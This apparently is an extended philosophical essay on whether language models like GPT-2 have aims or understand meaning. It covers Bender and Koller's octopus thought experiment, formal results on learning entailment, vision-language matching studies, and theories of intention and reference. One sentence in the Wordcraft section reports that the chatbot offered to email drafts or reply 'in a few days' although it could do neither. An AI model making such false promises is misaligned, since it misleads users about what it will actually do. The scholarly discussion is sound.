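That assumption is part of how people understand language at all. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." Since a trip can't attend a party, the listener works out that the speaker means people who have recently been to China and will presumably talk about it at length. The words alone don't supply this meaning, and the listener finds it by asking what somebody would be trying to say with them.

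Readers also find meaning in text that nobody was using to say anything. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned only patterns of words secretly takes over one end of a telegraph line. The woman at the other end describes a catapult she has invented and gets back "Cool idea, great job!" She accepts this as a meaningful reply, but only because she supplies all of its meaning herself. Agents who produce English usually have something to communicate, so she assumes that this one does.

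People can read meaning into the output of even a very simple program. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looked for keywords in what a person typed and filled in stock replies. If someone mentioned their mother, it might reply, "Tell me more about your family". Bender and Koller recall that people formed attachments to ELIZA even though they knew it was artificial. Readers also rely on poor cues when judging whether a human wrote something. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, although language models can write them too.

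Beliefs about the author also change how people judge the same text. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes research in which readers often rated AI stories above human ones until they learned who had written them.

A reader's sense of being addressed is therefore useless as evidence of whether GPT-2 had an aim. It would be evidence if readers were more likely to feel addressed when there was an aim behind the text. But people also felt addressed by ELIZA, which had no representation of them beyond a few matched keywords. There would be better evidence of an aim if a program changed its text for each reader in whatever way was needed to get the same reaction, but GPT-2's unicorn story would have been the same whoever was going to read it.

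### What professional writers missed

People who work with a model for weeks may notice more than people who read one sample. In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues commissioned 13 published writers to write short stories over eight weeks with Wordcraft, a text editor that could continue, expand or rewrite a passage. Wordcraft ran on LaMDA, a Google model that was later and larger than GPT-2 and had also been trained to be a safe and sensible conversational partner.

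Writers repeatedly complained that the model lacked "taste and intentionality". It would go along with any premise but had no narrative agenda. Its default voice was bland, and its plots drifted towards cliché. When Yudhanjaya Wijeratne set up a fantasy town whose heroes were cartographers and builders, Wordcraft's suggestions kept turning the story towards a warrior fighting off invaders. Joseph Mosconi preferred older, smaller models such as GPT-2 because he found their mistakes the interesting part and got new ideas from them. The chatbot also offered to email a draft or get back to a writer "in a few days", though it could do neither.

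Ippolito and colleagues trace the lack of taste to training that rewards a model equally for reconstructing good and bad prose, usually one word at a time. That is reasonable, but some of what the writers noticed came from Wordcraft's built-in instructions. Wordcraft suggested a character called Sarah for every participant's story because several examples in those instructions used that name. The researchers concede that the examples may also have been too simple and encouraged simple prose. Several writers abandoned their own plans and wrote the story that Wordcraft "seemed to want them to". The study found no agenda in the model, so the writers must largely have supplied the one they followed.

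The complaint about taste has since weakened somewhat. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred human excerpts for quality 82.7% of the time when the competing model was given only instructions and examples. When the model was further trained on a particular author's books, the judges preferred its excerpts. Apparently, a model can write tasteful prose by imitating an author who had taste. If so, the tastefulness of a text is poor evidence for or against its writer having had an aim.

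### Talking on autopilot

Constantin wrote under her essay on GPT-2 that people who aren't concentrating are "probably doing something very similar to a bot". In the essay itself, she quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had graded student essays for eighteen years and thought that the median student mostly learns which words go together. Hanson called such talk babbling, and found it in inspirational lectures and in polite conversation about the weather or somebody's ill mother.

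Such talk can still have an aim, though she may well be right about how it comes about. Someone who asks after your mother without thinking is still being friendly, and would be embarrassed if you took it as an insult. Hanson's students wanted to pass. As Grice noted, people can intend something without rehearsing the intention. So even if GPT-2 and a distracted person string words together in much the same way, the person can have an aim that the program lacks.

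The babblers also show why incoherence is only weak evidence against an aim. Their essays may not hold together, but they write them to get a mark, and a man with a high fever can ramble while trying to get a glass of water. Much of GPT-2's nonsense also depended on the sampling rule. Given the same two sentences, the network repeated a university's name over and over under one rule and produced talking cattle under another, and it would be strange if changing the rule gave the network a purpose or took one away. Incoherence does count against an aim that takes several paragraphs to carry out. For example, a writer who wanted people to believe in the unicorns would have had a reason to keep the number of horns consistent.

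## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

The four-horned unicorns in GPT-2's news story are weak evidence about whether the program had an aim, but they look like better evidence that it did not understand what it wrote. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text "has a priori no way to learn meaning", however few such mistakes it makes.

### The argument

Bender and Koller call the observable side of language its form, which includes marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to do, such as passing on information, asking for something or just being sociable. Meaning is then a set M of pairs:

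$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

Another relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part of its meaning that stays the same wherever people use it. When Nina wants to keep Omar from drinking bad milk, she writes "The milk is off" because the conventional meaning suits her purpose. Omar gets that meaning from his knowledge of English, then uses what he knows about Nina and the kitchen to work out what she intends. Bender and Koller hold that even conventional meaning involves something outside language, because it has to include some way of checking a sentence against the world.

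With these definitions, the argument goes like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and those intents are about things outside language.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it.
3. Models like GPT-2 and XLNet learn from expressions alone.
4. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out how they relate to intents, or even to conventional meanings.
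5. So these models cannot learn meaning, and do not understand the text they process.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. Nobody's intents appear in the training text, but learners often infer things they never observe directly. Astronomers, for example, inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a long commentary on the dispute, Julian Michael points out that statistical models often recover hidden variables from observed ones. Anyone who thinks meaning is different has to explain why, and Bender and Koller try to do so with thought experiments.

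### An octopus, a compiler and a heap of photographs

The octopus taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It knows no English but is extremely good at spotting patterns. It takes the second islander's place only once it can predict that person's replies to the first.

Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage small talk, because those messages are mostly social and only have to be coherent. A message about building a coconut catapult is harder to answer. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in much the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", but it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, build the catapult or suggest improvements. It replies with stock praise, which the islander accepts. Finally, a bear attacks the first islander, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer has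 to connect the words to real sticks and a real bear, and it also takes some reasoning and inventiveness. Bender and Koller say the octopus would now be found out, if the islander survived the attack.

Many people who understand English well would also fail to help with the bear. Michael reports that several readers made this objection when the paper came out. He thinks it misses the purpose of the example, which is to point out what the second islander can rely on and the octopus lacks. That is fair, but it means that the octopus's failure does not by itself show that it doesn't understand.

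The other two cases are narrower. Suppose somebody trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, then asks it to run a program and give the output. A program's meaning here is the function from its inputs to its outputs. The model has had no compiler and no record of what any program did with a particular input. Or suppose somebody trains a model on English text and many photographs, with nothing connecting the two, then shows it a picture of some dogs and asks how many are jumping.

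Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous and unfair, but they are interested in why. A system that had learned Java could run the program, and one that had learned English could answer the question about the dogs, so the training must have left out whatever it takes to learn these languages. The cases make clear what is missing from the data, but they don't show that a good enough learner could not reconstruct it, which premise 4 requires.

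Research on children gives the premise some support. Bender and Koller cite Dutch children who chose to watch German television but did not learn German from it. They also cite infants from English-speaking homes who learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a person in the room, but not by listening to television or radio. Toddlers learned the name of an object from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

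This is good evidence about children, but they learn from far less language than the models do. According to Jared Moore's *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022), an average American child has heard ten to fifty million words by the age of five. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor to GPT-2, processed about 300 billion tokens. A model may be able to learn from that much text what a toddler can't learn from German television.

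### What GPT-2 did with a bear and a sum

Bender and Koller put the bear problem to the second-largest GPT-2, with 774 million parameters. They wrote an opening in which a man called Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only sticks, and a survivalist starts to tell him what to do. They then printed the first five random continuations. The survivalist tells Robinson to

- punch the bear with a stick and run to the store;
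- go back to civilisation and fetch his gun;
- hold the sticks over his head, so that his heart will stop and he will feel no fear;
- "#YouCanDoIt", after which the text becomes a news report about a captured grizzly;
- strap the sticks to his chest and run away.

None of these would help anyone. Bender and Koller argue that this is because GPT-2 did not know what the prompt or its own sentences meant.

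They also had it continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a wrong answer (seven, six, ten and five), and the other became a story that gave no answer. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and they would argue that the same is true of "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

Michael objects that these tests measured GPT-2 on something other than what it had learned to do. The octopus practises imitating one islander and is then tested on the same task, but GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, where somebody who shouts about a bear may be a character in a comic story. People also often write what is unusual and leave out what is obvious, so a good predictor of text need not produce true sentences. For example, "black sheep" is a common phrase although most sheep are white.

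This works better for the bear example than for the sum. "Eight" is surely the most common number after "three plus five equals", even on the web. If GPT-2 had given it a probability of one half, it would miss five times in a row only about 3% of the time. So GPT-2 probably had not learned this fact very well, whatever the reason.

The forecast about other language models failed almost at once. According to Michael, the writer Gwern Branwen tried the prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. The bear advice did not impress Michael, since the training data almost certainly contained something like it. But the arithmetic refutes the forecast on Bender and Koller's own terms, because GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. In tests published with the model, it added two-digit numbers without error but got only about 80% of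 three-digit sums and a quarter of four-digit sums right.

Arithmetic of this kind stopped being a challenge long ago. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Bender and Koller had treated arithmetic as a world outside language to which a system must connect its words. If it is, a system that helps to prove theorems about numbers is connecting its words to that world fairly well.

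Even so, the proof does not refute their principle, because Claude is not a pure language model. Post-training adds people's judgements and checked answers, and current systems also learn from images. Bender and Koller allow that additions like these could supply meaning. They mention photographs and records of whether a conversation succeeded, and they regard tests of a program's output as partial grounding (connection to something outside the text).

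GPT-3's sums are a more direct challenge because nothing of that kind was added. Bender and Koller could reply that producing the right numeral is still only producing form. They made a similar argument about programs that learn to translate by training on separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. If these programs ever became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they wrote, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding.

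That reply is consistent, but if no success at producing text can be evidence against the principle, it is hard to see how GPT-2's failures with bears and sums could be evidence for it. Michael asks sceptics to treat both kinds of evidence alike. He also notes that Bender and Koller predict only that a system trained on form would fail some sufficiently sensitive test. They do not say which one, so passing any particular test does not refute the prediction. Potts and colleagues were more cautious in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They thought it far from obvious that such models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

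### What assertions give away

The Java example does not account for unit tests, short pieces of code that check that a program does what it should. A test might contain the line `assertEquals(add(3, 5), 8)`. A model that has to predict what comes after `assertEquals(add(3, 5),` will do best if it works out the sum. GitHub has many such lines, so the code contains information about what programs do when they run.

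Bender and Koller accept this, but say that a developer would need to equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests. Michael disagrees, and he seems to be right. The tests are easy to recognise from their form, and a model already encounters them while predicting the next token. One less obvious clue is that programs pick items out of lists by number, and the number almost always falls within the length of the list, so a learner can infer something about how arithmetic works.

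English has something similar, because people mostly say what they believe. From "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", a learner can infer that the two descriptions probably pick out the same animal. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much an ideal learner could learn from clues like these. The learner could ask an oracle any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. To succeed, it must give every expression a representation from which a second program, with no access to the oracle, can determine whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both can occur.

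They proved that the learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value everywhere it can occur. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of the expression e in the context κ, λ² for the empty context, and ∅ for "not a valid expression here". The condition is that, for every e and κ,

$$[\![e\mid\kappa]\!]=[\![e\mid\lambda^2]\!]\neq\varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad [\![e\mid\kappa]\!]=\varnothing$$

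Simple arithmetic meets this condition, since 2+6 equals 8 wherever it appears. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle on whether each has the same value as e, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the order becomes the representation of e. Expressions with the same value lead to the same string, so they get the same number. The learner can therefore group "2+6" with "8", but the procedure doesn't connect either expression to eight apples.

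Most languages are not like this. "She" refers to different people in different sentences, and a variable in a program can take different values. For such cases Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Every program contains some number n and a function that returns "true" if n is less than M. The learner has to find out in which programs this function has the same value as the plain word "true". If M is infinite, the answer is all of them. But if the learner has tried values of n up to a million and got "true" each time, M could still be a million and one. However many values it tries, some finite M would have produced the same results, so it can never determine that the two always match.

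Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens Bender and Koller's case about code. They expect something similar to hold for natural language but don't claim to have proved it. I hesitate to call this a problem about induction more than about text, because the oracle answers only certain questions. But a person limited to the same questions would fail in the same way.

The standard also allows no mistakes across infinitely many contexts. If n is at most a million, about twenty well-chosen questions are enough to find where M lies.

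Equality is only one part of meaning. Another is entailment, where one sentence cannot be true unless another is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a perfect model of text would contain the information needed to work out which sentences entail which, given certain assumptions about the people who write it. In the simplest version, writers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Then x entails y exactly when a writer who has just written x is as likely to go on to y as to repeat x:

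$$p(xy)=p(xx)$$

Suppose John has zero, one, two or three cats, with equal probability, and the language has only three sentences: "John has at least one cat", "John has at least two cats" and "Cats are animals". "At least two" followed by "at least one" has a probability of 0.056, the same as "at least two" twice, so "at least two" entails "at least one". "At least one" followed by "at least two" also has a probability of 0.056, but "at least one" twice has a probability of 0.118, because a truthful writer can write the second pair but not the first when John has only one cat. "At least one" therefore doesn't entail "at least two". A learner could detect these relations from text alone by counting how often each pair of sentences occurs.

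Real writers don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore proved a similar result for writers who follow Grice's later work on conversation, and try to be informative without wasting words. With $ for the end of a text, the test becomes

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Each side is the ratio of the probability of continuing with y to the probability of stopping. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, just as it adds none after y itself, so the two ratios are equal. This directly answers premise 4, at least for entailment. The writers' intents leave a pattern in the text, even though the text does not contain the intents themselves.

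Finding the pattern by counting would take an enormous amount of text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, would be enough for four-word sentences. Ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model might need less text, since it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never encountered.

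Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this on real language models. A test much like the theoretical one identified entailment well above chance across many models and datasets, though not perfectly, but the scores ran in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The theory did not account for how much people repeat themselves. The models had learned something about entailment, but the explanation based on Grice does not explain how it shows up in their probabilities.

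### From words to things

In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that it is a mistake to assume understanding is a single thing. They accept that a learner could know every entailment in English and still be unable to point to a cat, but deny that this shows a lack of understanding in general. Suppose somebody carrying a heavy box looks at you and calls out "Door!" You might understand the word in any of three senses: you can use it correctly in sentences, you can point to a door, or you can tell that the person wants help. Sahlgren and Carlsson think a language model can acquire the first ability, which they call structural understanding. They agree that a model trained only on text could not recognise a bear, though it might describe one accurately.

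On this view, the octopus argument concerns reference, the connection between words and things, and doesn't address what philosophers call inferential meaning, which concerns which statements follow from which others. That seems correct but incomplete. Bender and Koller say that models learn a useful "reflection of meaning" from text, but they don't call it meaning, so the disagreement is partly about how to use that word.

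The line between the two is also less clear than it seems. Michael imagines an octopus that has learned from text where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. It doesn't know what "light" or "warm" look like. Then it comes ashore and somebody shows it examples of the ends of each scale. It can now pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael thinks it learned the word partly from the text and partly from the examples. If so, text can teach much of what is needed for reference, and what it can't teach may be quite small.

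In principle, a learner could do without those few examples if the relations among words matched the relations among things closely enough that only one way of pairing them fitted. People use "cat" more like "dog" than like "aeroplane", and pictures of cats look more like pictures of dogs than like pictures of aeroplanes. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) tested this idea in an experiment very like Bender and Koller's photograph case.

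They took ten categories of picture and averaged a vision model's internal representations of the images in each category. They did the same for a language model and phrases naming the categories. This gave two tables of distances, X for the pictures and Y for the words. A program then looked for the pairing π of pictures with words that made the two tables as similar as possible:

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j} l\left(X_{ij},\,Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)$$

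Here l measures the mismatch between two distances. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, and a random pairing gets 10% of the categories right on average. With DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, the program got 80% right on one set of images and 100% on another.

In those tests, somebody had already sorted the images into categories. When a program had to do the sorting as well, the best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the images correctly, still far above the 10% expected by chance. Results got worse with more categories, even though Schnaus and colleagues selected the categories that matched best. Most of the language models also differed from GPT-2 because they had extra training to place sentences of similar meaning close together.

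Later work suggests that the match is real but rough. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours, according to DINOv2, with its caption's ten nearest neighbours, according to a language model. The two lists overlapped by 13.5% on average in a collection of 1,024 items, but by only 0.8% in a search among 15 million. That is still well above chance, but it leaves little agreement about detail. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car, in both models. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models continued to agree as the collection grew, so its size alone does not explain the drop. Stronger language models and richer captions did not produce a close match either.

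Some of the agreement may not come from learning. Schnaus and colleagues found that progressively shuffling the correct pairing made the tables of distances less alike, but they note that this also happens with networks whose parameters are still random. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) argues that such comparisons need untrained networks as a baseline, along with models trained on pictures and text together.

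A learner with separate collections of text and photographs might well match "dog" to the photographs of dogs and "aeroplane" to those of aeroplanes, which is more than Bender and Koller thought possible. Nothing here suggests that it could also count the dogs that are jumping. GPT-2 and XLNet had no photographs to match with words.

### How much the definition decides

Michael argues that the answer depends heavily on what counts as learning meaning. If it is a matter of behaviour, as in the Turing test, the octopus only has to send the right words, and it is not clear why a good enough learner of words could not do that. If it requires a connection to things outside language, a system without one fails by definition, however it behaves. Michael thinks this second reading still offers a useful warning, because a language model's training does not distinguish true statements from common beliefs,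 or from what newspapers and encyclopedias tend to report. People who use the model as a source of facts have to make that distinction themselves.

Jared Moore prefers a third standard, under which a system understands an utterance if it forms an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. By this standard, someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question, and neither has an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible message. One advantage of this standard is that researchers can investigate whether a network meets it by looking inside the network. In 2022, Moore thought language models understood parts of language, but not in the way people understand each other.

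Bender and Koller's definition also requires two kinds of meaning. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, distinguish linguistic meaning, which an expression has in any context, from speaker meaning, which is what somebody intends to communicate with it. The results on entailment and the colour example are about linguistic meaning. A system could learn from text that "The milk is off" entails "The milk is not fresh" and still not recognise that Nina is trying to save Omar's coffee. To recognise her aim, it would have to infer writers' goals from their text, as Andreas thinks language models do.

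## Can words mean something when nobody intends anything by them?

In their 1982 essay *Against Theory*, the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that marks have no meaning unless somebody intends something by them. Suppose a program with no aims prints "The milk is off" when the milk is fresh. Most people would call the sentence false, but Knapp and Michaels would say that it isn't a sentence. If they are right, a program without communicative intent can't write anything true or false.

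### A poem left by the waves

In Knapp and Michaels's example, someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza. The walker may decide that somebody wrote the poem, perhaps the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost. Or the walker may attribute it to erosion, in which case, they say, the marks "merely seem to resemble words". Pettersson thinks they took their cue from the critic P. D. Juhl, who had discussed texts that a monkey types by accident or that erosion produces on a rock.

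Knapp and Michaels argued that because there is no language without intention, the only real question about computers is whether they are capable of intentions. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* defends this position and holds that computers still seem incapable of them.

Stanley Fish, who had earlier located meaning in the reader, later adopted their view and gave his own example. In it, a rock seems to have the word "help" carved into it, but you then learn that erosion made the marks. Fish says you would lose all interest in interpreting them. You would certainly stop looking for someone to rescue, because nobody was calling for help, but that doesn't show that the marks fail to spell the word.

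Another critic, Toril Moi, objects that the walker on the beach recognises the words immediately and can't choose to see them as mere marks again. Defenders of Knapp and Michaels reply that anyone who reads the marks has already taken them to be intentional. The AI researcher Jerry Hobbs had an answer to this in *Against Confusion* (1988). He argued that the claim that only intentional marks can be interpreted is trivial if "intentional" just means "open to interpretation", and has counterexamples if it means more than that.

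Hobbs describes cases in which text has a meaning that nobody intended. In one, a *New York Times* article misprinted a word and said that the spacecraft Pioneer 10 carried a message in the form of a "plague" instead of a plaque. Readers have to understand the sentence to find it funny. In another, a pocket calculator displays 169.88 when someone subtracts 959.47 from 1129.35. Neither the user nor the manufacturer had that number in mind, but the user can enter it on a tax return and become legally responsible for it. Hobbs contrasts these cases with a program that strings English words together at random. If it happened to print "Ronald Reagan is a communist", nobody would believe the claim for that reason, and finding meaning in it would be like seeing a dog in a cloud.

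These examples are more persuasive than the beach example, about which Hobbs doubts anybody has firm intuitions. Still, none of the meaningful ones is purely accidental. The printer was setting an English newspaper, and engineers built the calculator to give correct answers. So a text can mean something that nobody intended on that occasion, but it may still need intentions somewhere in its history.

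### Readers without authors

Many literary critics had stopped looking to authors for the meaning of a text long before there were language models. As Henrickson and Meroño Peñuela (2022) describe in *The Hermeneutics of Computer-Generated Texts*, W. K. Wimsatt and M. C. Beardsley rejected the idea that the correct interpretation is the one the author intended. E. D. Hirsch held the opposite view, that a text's permanent meaning can only be its author's meaning. If Wimsatt and Beardsley are right, a critic doesn't need an author to begin interpreting a text. Henrickson and Meroño Peñuela think one could do a traditional close reading of a GPT-2 story about a battle with orcs, even though the story describes its hero as both in the thick of the fighting and taking no part in it.

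In 1960, Theo Lutz published a computer-generated Christmas poem in a German youth magazine under the name "electronus". *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* (Bajohr, 2024) quotes readers' letters about it. One reader complained about modern poets, and another didn't understand the poem but had the impression "that there is something behind it". Only one of the letter writers recognised it as the work of a computer. Lutz's teacher, the philosopher Max Bense, thought that such texts meant something only by accident, and only to a human reader.

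The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover go further and say that meaning resides in whoever receives the message. They conclude that American free speech law should protect search results and voice assistants' answers, whether or not anyone intended anything by them. Their view makes too many interpretations correct. If a reader's reaction were enough, someone who took "The milk is off" to mean that a machine called the Milk was switched off would be right, and so would someone who took a cloud for a message from a dog. Hobbs more carefully treats an interpretation as depending on both a text and a set of beliefs, so readers who offer one must also say which beliefs support it.

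Wimsatt and Beardsley don't need the extreme view, because they can say that a poem gets its meaning from the public rules of its language. But that only helps if something makes the marks English.

### A bat in the window

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that only the producer's intentions can do this. Their argument has two premises:

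1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.

To support the first, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for a bat of the flying kind, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her sentence is about, even when nobody around her could have guessed it. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm only if the speaker is comparing him with other small children.

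So far this covers only expressions that people can use in more than one way. To extend it to all expressions, they argue that sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot", for example, is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. A speaker therefore has to select one set of conventions, though not necessarily consciously. Sita has the necessary intention if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

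According to the second premise, nothing like this happens in a language model. The tokens it processes are often not units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same number whether it refers to the animal or to cricket equipment. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. The same kind of network can learn to process proteins, with nothing to indicate whether its numbers stand for words or amino acids.

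Some of the argument from tokens is weak. GPT-2 and XLNet are transformers. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, a transformer starts with the same list of numbers for an ambiguous word like "bank" every time, then replaces it with one that depends on the other words in the text. So the network can treat the two meanings of "bat" differently. Tokens don't carry labels for what they stand for, but neither do the signals in neurons. This doesn't show that GPT-2 intends to talk about bats, only that facts about tokens don't rule it out.

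The first premise has a bigger problem. If nobody intends either kind of bat, "A bat is stuck in the window" is ambiguous but not meaningless. It is false on both readings when the window is empty, and "A bat is not a fish" is true on both. To say that such sentences mean nothing when a model writes them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to rely on their more general claim that without an intention the marks don't belong to English at all.

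### Why meaningless text would still be useful

People learn things from chatbots, which is surprising if the text is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by adapting an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In their version, an ant crawls over sand and leaves a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. Sita can't help reading it, and she pretends, in effect, that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she finds in the trail "ersatz meaning".

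Readers choose the ersatz meaning that is likely to be most useful to them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On this view, "bat" strictly speaking means nothing here. But the answer is relevant only if it is about the animal, and readers learn something true if they take it that way rather than as a claim about sports equipment.

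This is a good account of how readers settle on an interpretation. It doesn't explain why the interpretation is so often true, since readers could interpret words traced by ants in the same way but couldn't learn zoology from them. Part of the explanation is presumably that the model learned from text in which people used "bat" to say true things about bats. That makes it seem less natural to call the meaning a pretence.

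Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that some text inherits its meaning. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning and the machine hasn't altered it. They deny that language models' output gets meaning this way, because the models don't copy text, but sometimes they do. GPT-2's copy of the Gettysburg Address should be as meaningful as a photocopy of Lincoln's speech. Their account implies that in the versions that departed from the original, the words stopped meaning anything at some point, although each still looked like the next word of a speech in English.

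### Names and the people who used them

The philosopher Saul Kripke gives a different account of inheritance. People can refer to Einstein even if all they believe about him, mistakenly, is that he invented the atomic bomb. They can do this because they learned the name from other people, who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to Einstein.

Steffen Koch, as well as Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, apply this to language models. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

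1. Someone can refer to a person by name without knowing anything true about that person, as long as a chain of earlier uses leads back to him or her.
2. The people who wrote the training text used names as part of such chains.
3. A model learns to use the names from that text.
4. So when the model produces a name, it refers to the person those writers were talking about.

In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell, someone who has never heard of Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. The claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's training text is more than form, because it consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". On this view, Bender and Koller's octopus could also refer to coconuts without being able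 to recognise one.

Kripke added a condition that is a problem for the third step. Anyone who takes over a name must intend to use it for the same person as their source did. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Koch answers that a model doesn't need this intention, because its design makes it keep using names as its sources did. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very slight even in people, and they see no clear argument that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even a slight intention to refer to Peano requires a concept of him that is distinct from the concept of an aardvark with the same name.

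Koch's claim about design has met with two other objections. He writes that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts this, since some of those texts come from people who were looking at a red beach ball when they called it red. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a model uses texts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone counting how often philosophers write "and" would make no use of what Kant was trying to say.

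"Just the same way" is too strong, but a weaker claim is enough for the argument. If everybody had called the victor of Austerlitz Bernard, GPT-2 would write "Bernard" where it now writes "Napoleon". Unlike a count of the word "and", GPT-2 goes on to use the name, and its use depends on how people used the name to talk about him. That dependence seems to be the part of Kripke's condition that matters.

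This also answers one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thought experiments. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. The community's text has the same statistics as English text, so a model trained on it would produce the same output as one trained on English. They conclude that the output doesn't depend on what people can understand by it. A defender of causal chains can agree that the marks would be the same and still say that the second model writes English\*, because its words come from speakers of English\*.

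Names that several people share are harder for the causal view to explain. In one version, due to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, a name refers to whoever is the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that "Muhammad" might then always refer to a famous boxer, even when a model is giving some other Muhammad his credit score. That can't be right, so the causal chain linking a name to a person has to run through the conversation as well as the training text.

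### Uttering words of a language

Green thinks this theory of names is unnecessary and starts from Austin instead. Austin divided the locutionary act of saying something into parts. One of these is the phatic act, which is uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. It doesn't require knowing what the words mean. Someone who has learned that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "The dog barks". The words still have their meaning, and if a dog is barking, the speaker has said something true without knowing it. If dust settles on the floor in the shape of that sentence, there are no words there, because grammar had no influence on where the dust fell.

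On this argument, language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar and to parts of speech. Words in a phatic act have their usual linguistic meaning, so the models' words do too. This applies to "not" and "every" as much as to names, and it doesn't assume that models learn or use language as people do. Green criticises *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* for inferring that a model's text has no meaning from its lack of communicative intent. The inference fails because words can have linguistic meaning without speaker meaning.

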